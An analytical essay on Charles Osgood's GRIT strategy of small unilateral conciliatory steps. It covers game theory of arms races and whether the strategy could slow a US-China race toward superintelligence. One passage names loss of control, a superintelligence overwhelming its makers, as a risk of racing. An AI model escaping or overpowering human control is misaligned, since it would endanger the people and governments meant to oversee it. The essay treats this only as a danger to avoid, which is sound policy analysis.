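# Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction and the Prospect of US–China Limits on AI

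## Why rivals race when both would prefer restraint

Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for winding down an arms race. The American psychologist Charles Osgood, who thought of it as an arms race in reverse, set it out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small conciliatory act, carries it out without waiting for the rival's agreement, and invites the rival to respond with some conciliatory act of its own. The first side takes a larger step if the rival reciprocates and keeps its steps small otherwise. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to answer an attack. *Escalation or Reconciliation*, a Peace Magazine article on the war in Ukraine, describes the core of the strategy similarly.

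Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation with the United States, the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons in mind. The United States and China are now in a similar contest over artificial intelligence, and whether his proposal could help there depends on why rivals race. One reason is fear, which can lead two peaceable states to arm against each other. Another is temptation, since a state that arms while its rival does not gains an advantage.

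### The spiral

The best-known account of the fear is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which starts from the absence of any world government that could enforce a promise between states. Each state has to see to its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy built to protect merchant ships can also raid a neighbour's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies.

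Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began to build one too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but Germans knew that in any quarrel their own colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet, whatever Britain intended the fleet for.

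Suppose two states want only to keep what they have. The first adds missiles in case the second attacks. The second can see the missiles but not the motive, so it adds some too, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* stresses that states can fuel this competition even when they seek only security.

If one side does want to expand, however, the other's alarm is justified, and the expansionist may accept a conciliatory gesture without returning it. Much of the argument over GRIT depends on which kind of rival a state faces, and neither side can observe that directly. Jervis adds that even a peaceful government cannot bind its successors.

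He argues that the severity of the spiral depends above all on how badly a state would suffer if it showed restraint and its rival took advantage. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could watch disturbances on the Continent and wait until an aggressor revealed itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs. Americans disagreed about how much danger they faced when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

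*US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) finds this spiral between Washington and Beijing, with each side reading the other's defensive measures as offensive. China tested an intercontinental missile in the Pacific, and the United States test-launched one of its own in February 2025. The spiral also extends to AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

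AI also makes the ambiguity worse, leaving a rival very little evidence for telling defence from offence. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in the same volume that the civilian and military versions of a system often function identically.

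### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Apart from fear, a state sometimes has reason to arm because it would gain by doing so even if it were sure its rival would not. The standard model of that temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. In the accompanying story, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work done at RAND in the 1950s, two captured partners in crime must each choose between betraying the other and staying silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

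The payoffs below come from a 1960s University of Michigan experiment that Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues describe in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*. Here they are labeled as an arms race.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets −20, B gets 40 |
| **A arms** | A gets 40, B gets −20 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 20 by doing the same and 40 by arming. If B arms, A loses 20 by restraining itself and gets zero by arming. Arming is better for A in both cases, and B reasons in the same way. So both arm and get zero, when mutual restraint would have given them 20 each.

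Pilisuk and colleagues also built a version of the game that allowed partial restraint. Each player had twenty tokens and could turn any number of them from missiles to factories. Under their formula, each missile a player gives up lowers that player's payoff by one unit and raises the other's by two. A small concession therefore brings only a small loss, and both players gain when they trade concessions one for one. Jervis notes that in a single round the only rational move is to defect, or refuse to cooperate, but over an indefinite series of rounds cooperation can leave a player better off.

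The second game, which Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, differs in one payoff. If all the hunters hold their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. A hunter who is sure the others will stay has no reason to leave, so he leaves only if he suspects that another will.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives illustrative payoffs for two states that might race to build powerful AI. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better once p exceeds one in nine, which requires little trust.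 As Jervis argued, how much a state loses by being caught out also matters. If the payoff for holding back alone is −20, the figure in the Michigan game, instead of 0, p has to exceed about 72 per cent, even though each side still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

In a trust dilemma, anything that makes a rival more confident of one's restraint can lead both sides to hold back, and a unilateral first step may do that. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the other player gains more by exploiting a first step than by returning it. Repeated play weakens that incentive, because a player who exploits a concession can expect no more of them.

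### Does racing to superintelligence defeat the racer?

People who argue for an AI race commonly describe it in terms that fit the prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, sums up their reasoning: if we do not build it they will, and that would be worse. The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the game in their title. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system as able as skilled people across most mental work; superintelligence means one far abler than any person.)

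Katzke and Futerman dispute the description by starting from the assumptions behind the case for racing. These are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if the leap in capability were sudden, since rivals would otherwise keep pace or interfere, and if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. They argue that even if all this is true, a racing state must still overcome three dangers.

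The first danger of racing is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip plants while it still can. The racer avoids this danger only if the rival has not noticed what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it may win. In the first case there was no need to race. Secrecy is unlikely, given the energy, supply chains and staff involved. If the rival thinks it may win, the race is so close that it leaves no time for safety. Spying by the rival makes matters worse, because success erodes the racer's lead and failure makes an attack more attractive.

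Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm any army could overwhelm its maker's, and a sudden leap in capability leaves the least time to learn how to govern it. The last danger is that the few people in command of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. In the United States, this could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend. If both governments recognized these dangers, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the race would be a trust dilemma.

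Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion but list slightly different risks: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. They are more doubtful about war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger of war would rise sharply if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

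Much of this argument depends on the premise that AI could give one state a decisive advantage. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, argues that AGI will not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear adversary or build a perfect defence. If he is right, states have less reason to start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, and less reason to race. Kreps holds that a quick and fairly open advance could be safer than a long, opaque one, because uncertainty about rivals produces miscalculation. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, arguing that speed is itself the problem because it already leads companies to cut corners.

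One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows why shared danger is not enough to make rivals hold back. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider both outcomes equally fatal to the United States, they will build it. Each side also needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman so strongly emphasize verification, meaning checks by inspection or technical means that a state is doing what it said.

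*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for two rival states to stop racing. Each state chooses to race or to pause, and a win by a racing state carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what the technology requires. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, each state races even if the other pauses. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do.

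These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds. A pausing state in the model can still win, so a "pause" there looks more like slow and careful development than a halt. The choice also depends on the cost as leaders perceive it. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, polls and new government institutes, but those are indirect signs of what a president would risk. The unequal case is less encouraging for anyone hoping that the front-runner will go first, because for some values it is rational for the front-runner to pause while the laggard races to take advantage.

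### What a limit on AI could mean, and for whom

Governments could limit the making, release or use of AI models. Models are made in training runs, computations that often last months. Governments could cap the size of these runs or agree to a moratorium, halting them for a fixed time or for as long as others refrain. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed, as Roussel and colleagues recount, but the laboratories went on training. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

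Testing before release is a milder measure, since a company may train what it likes but must examine the result. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Competition weakens even voluntary tests. Brundage notes that companies now report outside testing periods of a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months.

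Bans on certain uses of AI do not restrict its training or release. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state agency, cited in the same report, referred more generally to keeping AI under human control.

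The United States and China matter most because few other countries have the means to build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Roussel and colleagues justify modeling only two players by the "immense concentration" of computing infrastructure and talent, and expect that more players would make a stable pause harder. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so a crisis between them over AI would also be a nuclear crisis. Private companies build most of these models, and they face the same problem as the two countries. According to Brundage, the three leading American laboratories each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

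Analysts disagree about whether China is racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to do so. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's roadmap is weak evidence of a government's intentions, but a rival government may act on it without waiting for stronger evidence.

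### Four answers

Osgood proposes that one side begin with a series of small, announced steps of restraint. If fear drives the race, these steps give the rival better evidence of that side's intentions than words would, and the weapons it keeps make the consequences of misjudging the rival bearable. Proposals by He for Washington and Beijing similarly have one side restrain itself first and expect the other to respond, though he warns that the rival may see this as weakness and voters at home may see it as appeasement.

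Others would only match the rival's moves. The simplest such rule is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It suits a repeated prisoner's dilemma because exploitation brings an immediate penalty. Unlike GRIT, it allows no further concessions after an early one goes unanswered.

A third school doubts that a state can show good intent through small steps, because a hostile state could take the same steps to lull its opponent. Only a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would be unlikely to take, would count as evidence. This school therefore sees Osgood's caution as the weakness in his method, and holds that a government must give up something it values to be believed.

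The last answer is to keep the lead and not restrain oneself at all. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said after his September 2026 summit with Xi that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by at least a year and perhaps two. At the summit, the two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, so keeping the lead has not, in practice, ruled out talking.

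## Osgood's case for announced first steps

Osgood was a psychologist who studied language before he turned to the arms race. He took his doctorate at Yale in 1945, spent most of his career at the University of Illinois and was president of the American Psychological Association in 1963–64. Psychologists remember him chiefly for the semantic differential, which measures a word's connotations by asking people to rate it between opposites such as good and bad, or strong and weak. In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, the nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood recommends his strategy as a way for Washington and Moscow to resume nuclear talks. She notes that he also sat on an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

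Osgood wrote about the strategy for more than twenty years. The title of an early paper, *Suggestions for Winning the Real War with Communism* (1959), gives some idea of the readers he hoped to persuade. He followed it with an 82-leaf typescript at Illinois, *Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction* (1960), and a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A 1980 paper set out ten rules, as did his *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), an article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine that gives his reason for each. In the article, he recalled noticing the initials GRIT while doodling at a conference in the early sixties. He disliked acronyms but kept this one because it suggested the determination and patience the strategy would need.

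### An arms race as a chain of single acts

In an arms race, one government decides by itself to build a weapon, and the other sees it and, without negotiating, decides to build one too. The political scientist Mulford Sibley, an advocate of disarmament, concluded that arms races already consist of unilateral initiatives, and that the open question was whether such initiatives could work as well for peace as they had for war. The engineer Jerome Wiesner described the same pattern in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He wrote that the Soviet Union had matched each American advance in weapons that he and his colleagues had worked on, and he thought each country was in effect racing against itself.

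The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* reported a talk Osgood gave to a student disarmament group in October 1961. He said every move in the cold war brought a military reaction from the other side and confirmed each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman. But he saw some hope that two governments that reacted so quickly to hostile acts might also react to friendly ones. He gave an example from earlier that year, when the Soviet Union returned airmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, President Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had ended, and newspapers in both countries began to portray the other side differently.

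His 1983 article describes the reversal more exactly. In what he called calculated escalation, a government deliberately raises the danger until its rival can bear no more. It acts unilaterally, each step provokes a more aggressive response, and the steps are gradual because technology and logistics allow nothing faster. Tension therefore rises until the contest ends in victory, defeat or mutual destruction. Osgood proposed keeping the pattern of small, unilateral steps and responses, but using each one to lower tension.

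Escalation and de-escalation are not quite symmetrical, however. Fear is enough to make a state respond to its rival's new missiles, because ignoring them may be dangerous. But a state loses nothing immediately by ignoring a concession, and in a prisoner's dilemma it gains. Osgood therefore needed a reason for a rival to respond to concessions as reliably as to threats, and he looked for one in psychology.

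Osgood used the term "Neanderthal mentality" for mental habits that he thought nearly everyone shares and few people notice in themselves. The most important was what he called psycho-logic, a preference for ideas that fit together. If we are good and fair, our opponents must be bad and unfair, so we accept stationing our own troops next to an enemy but are outraged when the enemy does the same. He thought people also avoid unpleasant thoughts, so they find it easy to vote for more weapons but hard to think about using them. Stress makes matters worse, he argued, because frightened people fall back on their most familiar responses when they need a new one. Immediate and concrete rewards, such as a profitable arms contract, also influence people more than a remote and abstract danger such as nuclear war.

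The evidence for these habits is uneven. Osgood cited experiments in which people produced sentences like "Tom is tall and strong" faster than "Tom is tall but weak", along with studies of how groups make poor decisions under stress. The sentence experiments are weak evidence about how a Soviet defence ministry makes decisions. The spiral also does not depend on these habits, since in Jervis's account even clear-headed governments can fall into it. But Osgood's psychology suggests that the spiral is hard to reverse, because people who have divided the world into good and bad will probably take an enemy's friendly gesture for a trick. He mentions that many Americans in the 1960s thought even the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was a trick. Reassuring words or a single gesture would therefore achieve little, and much of the detail in his rules follows from that expectation.

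### Rules that protect the side going first

The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book. The later list has ten, and Bidgood observes that Osgood's 1980 version puts much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. Four of the ten rules in the 1983 article are meant to provide that protection.

The initiator must always keep enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on any nuclear attacker. Osgood saw this capacity as both a deterrent and a secure base from which a country could take limited risks. He also required the government to say openly that the weapons are for retaliation and to keep only as many as deterrence requires. A country that kept adding to its arsenal while making small gestures would still be in an arms race.

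The initiator must also be able to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size. Otherwise, in a local crisis, it would have to choose between giving way and nuclear war. Osgood wanted rough parity wherever the two sides' forces faced each other, but both sides could reduce their forces and still keep parity. He advised starting reductions in the calmest regions and moving gradually to the tense ones.

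If the rival makes a genuine response of suitable size, the initiator can take a larger step next; otherwise, it continues with steps of about the same risk. Osgood called this the self-regulating part of the strategy, because the initiator risks more only after the rival has given it some reason to.

Finally, Osgood argued that the steps should vary in kind and place. They might be scientific, economic, cultural or legal as well as military, and they should not all concern one weapon or one continent. A country that gave up only submarines, or withdrew only from Europe, would soon be weak in that area. Variety also gives the rival many ways to respond, whereas a series of steps all pressing on the same point would narrow its choices and might even feel threatening.

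### Rules that draw an answer

The remaining rules concern how the rival will interpret the steps. Osgood wanted the initiator to declare a complete change of policy at the outset and then keep to it. He thought governments could not mix threats with conciliation the way military planners mix weapons, because threats make people aggressive, promises make them conciliatory, and each makes the other harder to believe. Governments would therefore have to control a peace policy as tightly as they control a war. This is hard for a large state, because one agency going about its usual business can undo the work of the rest. In May 1960, for example, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, and the summit collapsed.

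Each step also needs a public announcement in advance that describes it as part of the policy. Even a friendly act can alarm a rival that does not expect it, and the announcement helps the rival interpret it. Osgood warned against opening with a large, sudden step, which the rival might take for a loss of nerve and exploit. The 1962 rules also required that the rival be unable to predict the kind, place or time of a step before its announcement, probably to deny it the chance to prepare. The ten rules of 1983 omit this requirement.

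The announcement should invite the rival to respond without prescribing how. The rival has to understand that the process will not go far unless it responds, and world opinion can press for a response only if the public knows that one has been invited. But if the initiator specifies what it wants, the invitation becomes a demand, which implies punishment for refusal. Osgood would accept any act with the same intent. He believed that an opponent softens most through its own voluntary acts of conciliation, so a response the rival chooses is worth more than one it makes under pressure.

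Once the initiator announces a step, it must carry it out on time, even if the rival has promised nothing. Osgood regarded this as the best evidence of sincerity. The government can take this risk because it judged, before announcing the step, that it could bear the consequences if the rival did not reciprocate.

The initiator must also keep taking steps for a considerable period, even if the other side responds poorly or not at all. Osgood compared the effect to repeatedly hitting a nail. Each act may be trivial, but the pressure to respond builds as the acts accumulate. He admitted that this rule annoyed most military men. In the 1962 version he went further, saying the initiator should carry on despite events elsewhere that increase tension.

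Last, the steps should be clear in meaning and easy for the rival to check. Rivals keep secrets from each other and suspect the worst, so even actions can mislead. Osgood recommended starting with steps whose meaning is obvious, while little is at stake, in the hope that both sides would become less suspicious and therefore less resistant to inspection.

Osgood never says how long a considerable period is, which matters because unanswered steps accumulate even though they do not get larger. A country that makes twenty small concessions can lose as much as one that makes a single large concession.

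### An imagined sequence in 1962

Suppose that in February 1962 Kennedy announces that the United States will spend the year reducing tension with the Soviet Union through unilateral actions. He adds that American bombers and missile submarines will remain ready to answer an attack. The United States then takes three steps. Kennedy announces each one a month ahead and invites the Soviet government to respond however it prefers.

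- On 1 April the United States alters its early-warning system so that it also serves the Soviet Union. Osgood suggested this at Harvard as a way to show that a country has no plan to strike first.
- On 1 June it lifts its restrictions on visits by Soviet scientists.
- On 1 September it closes an air base in a quiet region, while reporters and officers from neutral countries watch.

In the best outcome, the Soviet government brings some of its troops home from Hungary in May. This is nothing like the American step, but it has the same intent, so it counts as reciprocation. Washington can then close two bases in September instead of one, and the following year it might turn to Europe, where a misjudgement would do more harm. This success creates a danger, because a patient opponent could answer every small step in order to receive the large one. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's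 point that a rival's good record on small matters does not guarantee its conduct when the stakes are higher, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round.

If the Soviet press calls it all propaganda and the government does nothing, the United States still carries out the June and September steps on schedule. It then announces more steps of about the same size in other fields and places. By December it has lost a base and some secrecy but can still destroy the Soviet Union. It may also have gained some sympathy abroad, and the Soviet government will find it harder to justify its own new weapons. That gain is hard to measure, and a sceptic could reasonably put it at zero.

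The hardest case for Osgood's proposal is an opponent that exploits a concession. Suppose Soviet aircraft move into the country that the Americans have just left. Osgood prescribed a conventional response on the spot, in proportion to the move, while the other steps continue. Because the steps were varied, the damage is limited to one region. But sending forces back is a threat, and Osgood held that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility. He could argue that resisting a particular encroachment is different from abandoning the policy, but the Soviet government might not see the difference. His rules also do not specify how far to cut back or when to stop. Psychologists who later programmed GRIT for laboratory games had to decide this themselves, and one team had the strategy retaliate to some degree.

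The Michigan game described by Pilisuk and colleagues can put numbers on these outcomes. Each player starts with twenty missiles, and a player who gives up a missile loses one unit while the rival gains two. In the table, A gives up one missile, then two, three and four, and B matches each step.

| Step | Missiles each side has given up in total | A's score while waiting for B | A's score after B's answer |
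|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A is never more than one unit worse off than when it started, even though its steps keep growing. After the third exchange, it can take the fourth step, get nothing back and still be ahead. Osgood told his critics that every course in the nuclear age is risky, including doing nothing, but that with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". The arithmetic supports this claim if the rival reciprocates.

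Small steps alone do not protect A from a rival that never reciprocates. Suppose A starts with twenty missiles and gives up one at a time while B gives up none. A is down four units after four steps and twenty after twenty steps, the same loss it would have suffered by disarming completely on the first day. The requirement to keep a retaliatory force limits this loss. If A needs twelve missiles to retaliate, it can give up only eight and lose only eight units.

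A would do even worse if B matched all four steps and then took back its ten missiles. A would fall from 10 to −10, and B would rise to 20. A could also rebuild, but in practice that takes time. A is therefore safest when B's reciprocal steps are hard to undo quickly, which Osgood's ten rules do not mention.

### Disarmament, negotiation and GRIT

The word "unilateral" caused Osgood some trouble because many people associated it with unilateral disarmament. In his 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defines unilateral disarmament as one side rapidly and completely dismantling its armed forces, or at least its nuclear weapons, whatever the opponent does. Its advocates still expect the opponent to follow, and think the military risk is smaller than the risk of continuing to arm. The mathematician Donald Brennan replied in *Daedalus* that complete disarmament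 and non-resistance might conceivably save lives but would be unlikely to preserve a country's political independence.

Brennan's objection does not apply to GRIT, since Osgood's initiator never gives up the ability to retaliate. Wiesner's comes closer to applying. He thought the Western allies could not safely halt the arms race by unilateral action, and that nations would have to work together to reach agreements. If he meant that unilateral steps were not enough by themselves, Osgood could have agreed.

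Osgood wanted the same result as the negotiators. In a negotiated exchange, neither side moves until both have agreed on terms, usually what each will give up, when, and how the other will check. The terms protect both sides, but they also let each wait for the other to concede first. In 1961 Osgood thought disarmament talks looked futile in the prevailing atmosphere, and he hoped unilateral steps would give them momentum. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes his 1962 book, which describes GRIT as "more like courtship than marriage". Each side watches the other and moves in its own way, sometimes leading and sometimes following.

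This looseness makes it hard to tell whether the other side has reciprocated. A treaty defines compliance, but a government practising GRIT has to judge whether some unrelated Soviet act was an answer, a coincidence or an empty gesture, and whether it was large enough to justify a bigger step. Opponents at home will judge differently. On the other hand, the two sides need not have similar forces or agree on what counts as equivalent, which is often where negotiations stall. Osgood complained in 1983 that the two SALT agreements on strategic arms had allowed both superpowers to increase their nuclear capabilities.

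### A strategy in search of a theory

Horowitz's essay describes unilateral initiatives as a strategy in search of a theory. He called the idea noble, thought it more relevant than its opponents supposed, and did not want peace campaigners to abandon it. But he complained that its advocates took for granted several doubtful assumptions about states and people. He was writing about a group that included Sibley, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and the only work of Osgood's he lists is a short 1963 article. Some of his objections therefore apply to Osgood more than others do.

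According to Horowitz, the strategy assumes that the American and Soviet systems are growing more alike, because only then would the Soviet Union be willing or able to follow an American lead. He doubted that they were. Even if their economies did converge, he argued, each government depended on ideological rivalry to motivate its citizens, and goodwill could not end a conflict of national interests. Osgood could answer that GRIT requires only that the Soviet government would rather avoid nuclear war and notices what the United States does. If those conditions do not hold, the United States will learn this from the early steps, at little risk. Horowitz had some grounds for his reading, since Osgood pleads in his 1983 article for world government and for forms of political organization more altruistic than either unbridled capitalism or unbridled communism, but none of GRIT's ten rules depends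 on those hopes.

Horowitz also thought that the strategy required a vast change in psychology without any matching change in military and economic thinking. He argued that officials under stress behave irrationally, and that there was little evidence an extremely rational policy could succeed among them. This is an odd charge, because Osgood began from human irrationality and made his steps small, repeated and public for that reason. The objection is stronger against the government that goes first. Its officials have the same mental habits as everyone else, yet they must give up threats, ignore early rebuffs and control every agency for months. Osgood answered in 1983 that change would have to come from enlightened leaders, which does not explain how a country gets them.

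GRIT shows less of the altruism that Horowitz found in unilateralism. He believed that unilateralism treats altruism as a motive as strong as egoism, that theories of deterrence assume pure egoism, and that both are too simple. Osgood's initiator keeps its weapons and takes larger risks only if its rival reciprocates, and the rival has selfish reasons to do so, since it too would be safer and could spend less. But GRIT does require the rival to see its interest that way. A government that wants to expand has no reason to, and Osgood's psychology, which explains how decent people come to fear each other, explains little about such a government.

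Osgood's case is weakest on domestic interests. Horowitz pointed out that factory workers in the arms industry had gained from the arms race and would fear for their jobs. Unlike Sibley, he saw no reason to expect the labour movement to support disarmament. Osgood knew that his strategy would meet resistance at home, and he accused the arms industry of timing its scare campaigns to coincide with votes in Congress. But his rules are for the two governments and do nothing for workers whose factories close, though small steps would at least close fewer factories at once.

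Horowitz concluded that talks between the two powers should come first. He wanted them to agree on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, removing missiles from foreign territory, cutting military spending by set amounts each year and reducing the risk of accidental war. In his view, steady negotiation and some settlement of the disputes over Berlin, Cuba and South-East Asia would make unilateral steps possible later. Osgood wanted unilateral steps first, because he thought a lack of trust was blocking progress in negotiations. Horowitz's own examples give Osgood some support. He credited unilateral pressure, if not initiative, with a part in the hot line between Washington and Moscow and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, both of which came while Berlin and Cuba were still unsettled. He also warned against treating every easing of tension as a victory for unilateralism.

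## Three rival views: match moves, pay a real cost, or keep the lead

Horowitz wanted the superpowers to settle some of their disputes before either made unilateral concessions. Other critics accept that one side may have to move first, but think it should stop sooner than Osgood advised if the rival does not respond, or start with a more painful step. Some think a country in the lead has no good reason to go first.

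### Match the rival's moves

The argument for matching rests largely on a computer tournament that Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got none. Fourteen programs, and a fifteenth that moved at random, met in games of 200 moves. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second round with 62 entries from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again.

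A player using tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. Rapoport's tit-for-tat program won on total points by drawing cooperation out of many different opponents. Axelrod credits four qualities for this success. The player never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again, and follows a rule that opponents soon work out.

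Osgood's rules share most of these qualities, but not prompt retaliation. Axelrod began his project believing that people should be slow to anger, and the value of a quick response was one of his biggest surprises. If a player lets a defection pass, the other side learns that defecting works, and that lesson gets harder to undo with time. He thought the Soviet Union sometimes probed the limits of its arms agreements, and that the United States should respond early, before the probes added up and called for a large and dangerous response. In an essay adapted from the book, Axelrod attributes such probes to both superpowers.

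By this reasoning, Osgood's advice to keep taking steps for a considerable period seems to risk large losses. If a rival always defects in a ten-round game, a player using tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects, scoring 9 points, one fewer than by defecting throughout. A player who cooperates for five rounds and then defects scores only 5, while the rival gets 30 instead of 14. Smaller steps would reduce these losses, as Osgood intended, but the rival would still learn that it can safely ignore them.

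Axelrod also shows how much players must value future rounds for cooperation to be the best response to tit-for-tat. Let w be the weight that players give to each round relative to the one before it. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round. Defecting forever earns 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards, which is worse than cooperating if w is above one-half. Defecting every other round earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, which is worse than cooperating if w is above two-thirds. With these payoffs, then, cheating a tit-for-tat player brings no gain as long as the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

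Axelrod writes that "the foundation of cooperation is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". In the First World War, soldiers on the western front often disobeyed orders and spared the enemy's ration wagons, because the enemy could shell theirs in return. Osgood, by contrast, designed his early steps to reduce distrust.

Osgood and Axelrod both favored small steps, though for different reasons. Osgood wanted them small so that the initiator could survive if the other side did not reciprocate. Axelrod wanted them small so that neither side would find cheating worthwhile, and he recommended dividing arms treaties into many stages. Suppose two states plan a single exchange with his payoffs. Either can gain 2 points by cheating, and the other has no later round in which to retaliate. If they divide the exchange into ten equal stages, cheating in the first gains only 0.2 points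 and risks cooperation in the other nine, which are worth 1.8 points more if both sides cooperate than if both cheat. Cheating in the last stage is still tempting, and if both sides know which stage is last, each may expect cheating there and be tempted to cheat earlier too. The arrangement therefore works best when neither side knows which stage will be last.

Diplomats often divide an exchange in this way and also try to have both sides move at once, so that neither has to go first. Axelrod recounts that after the 1973 war Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages, coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Axelrod suggests a similar bargain for the South China Sea, in which the United States would carry out fewer naval freedom-of-navigation operations while China cut back its "grey zone" activities, such as the use of maritime militias. He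 warns that a government may feel betrayed if its restraint goes unanswered, and simultaneous moves reduce that danger.

Osgood's best reply is that the result of tit-for-tat depends on the starting position. A player using it opens with cooperation, but by 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had been arming against each other for well over a decade. Two players who copy each other's last move from that position will go on defecting forever. To stop, one of them has to cooperate when the rule requires defection, which is what Osgood proposed.

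Axelrod recognized that an accidental defection can also trap two tit-for-tat players in alternating retaliation, with each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. He suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" to let such feuds die down. He also cites Richard Betts's proposal that NATO respond to a Soviet mobilization automatically but on a smaller scale, perhaps with one American division for every three Soviet ones. When he reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading each move, players cooperated less, but tit-for-tat still won.

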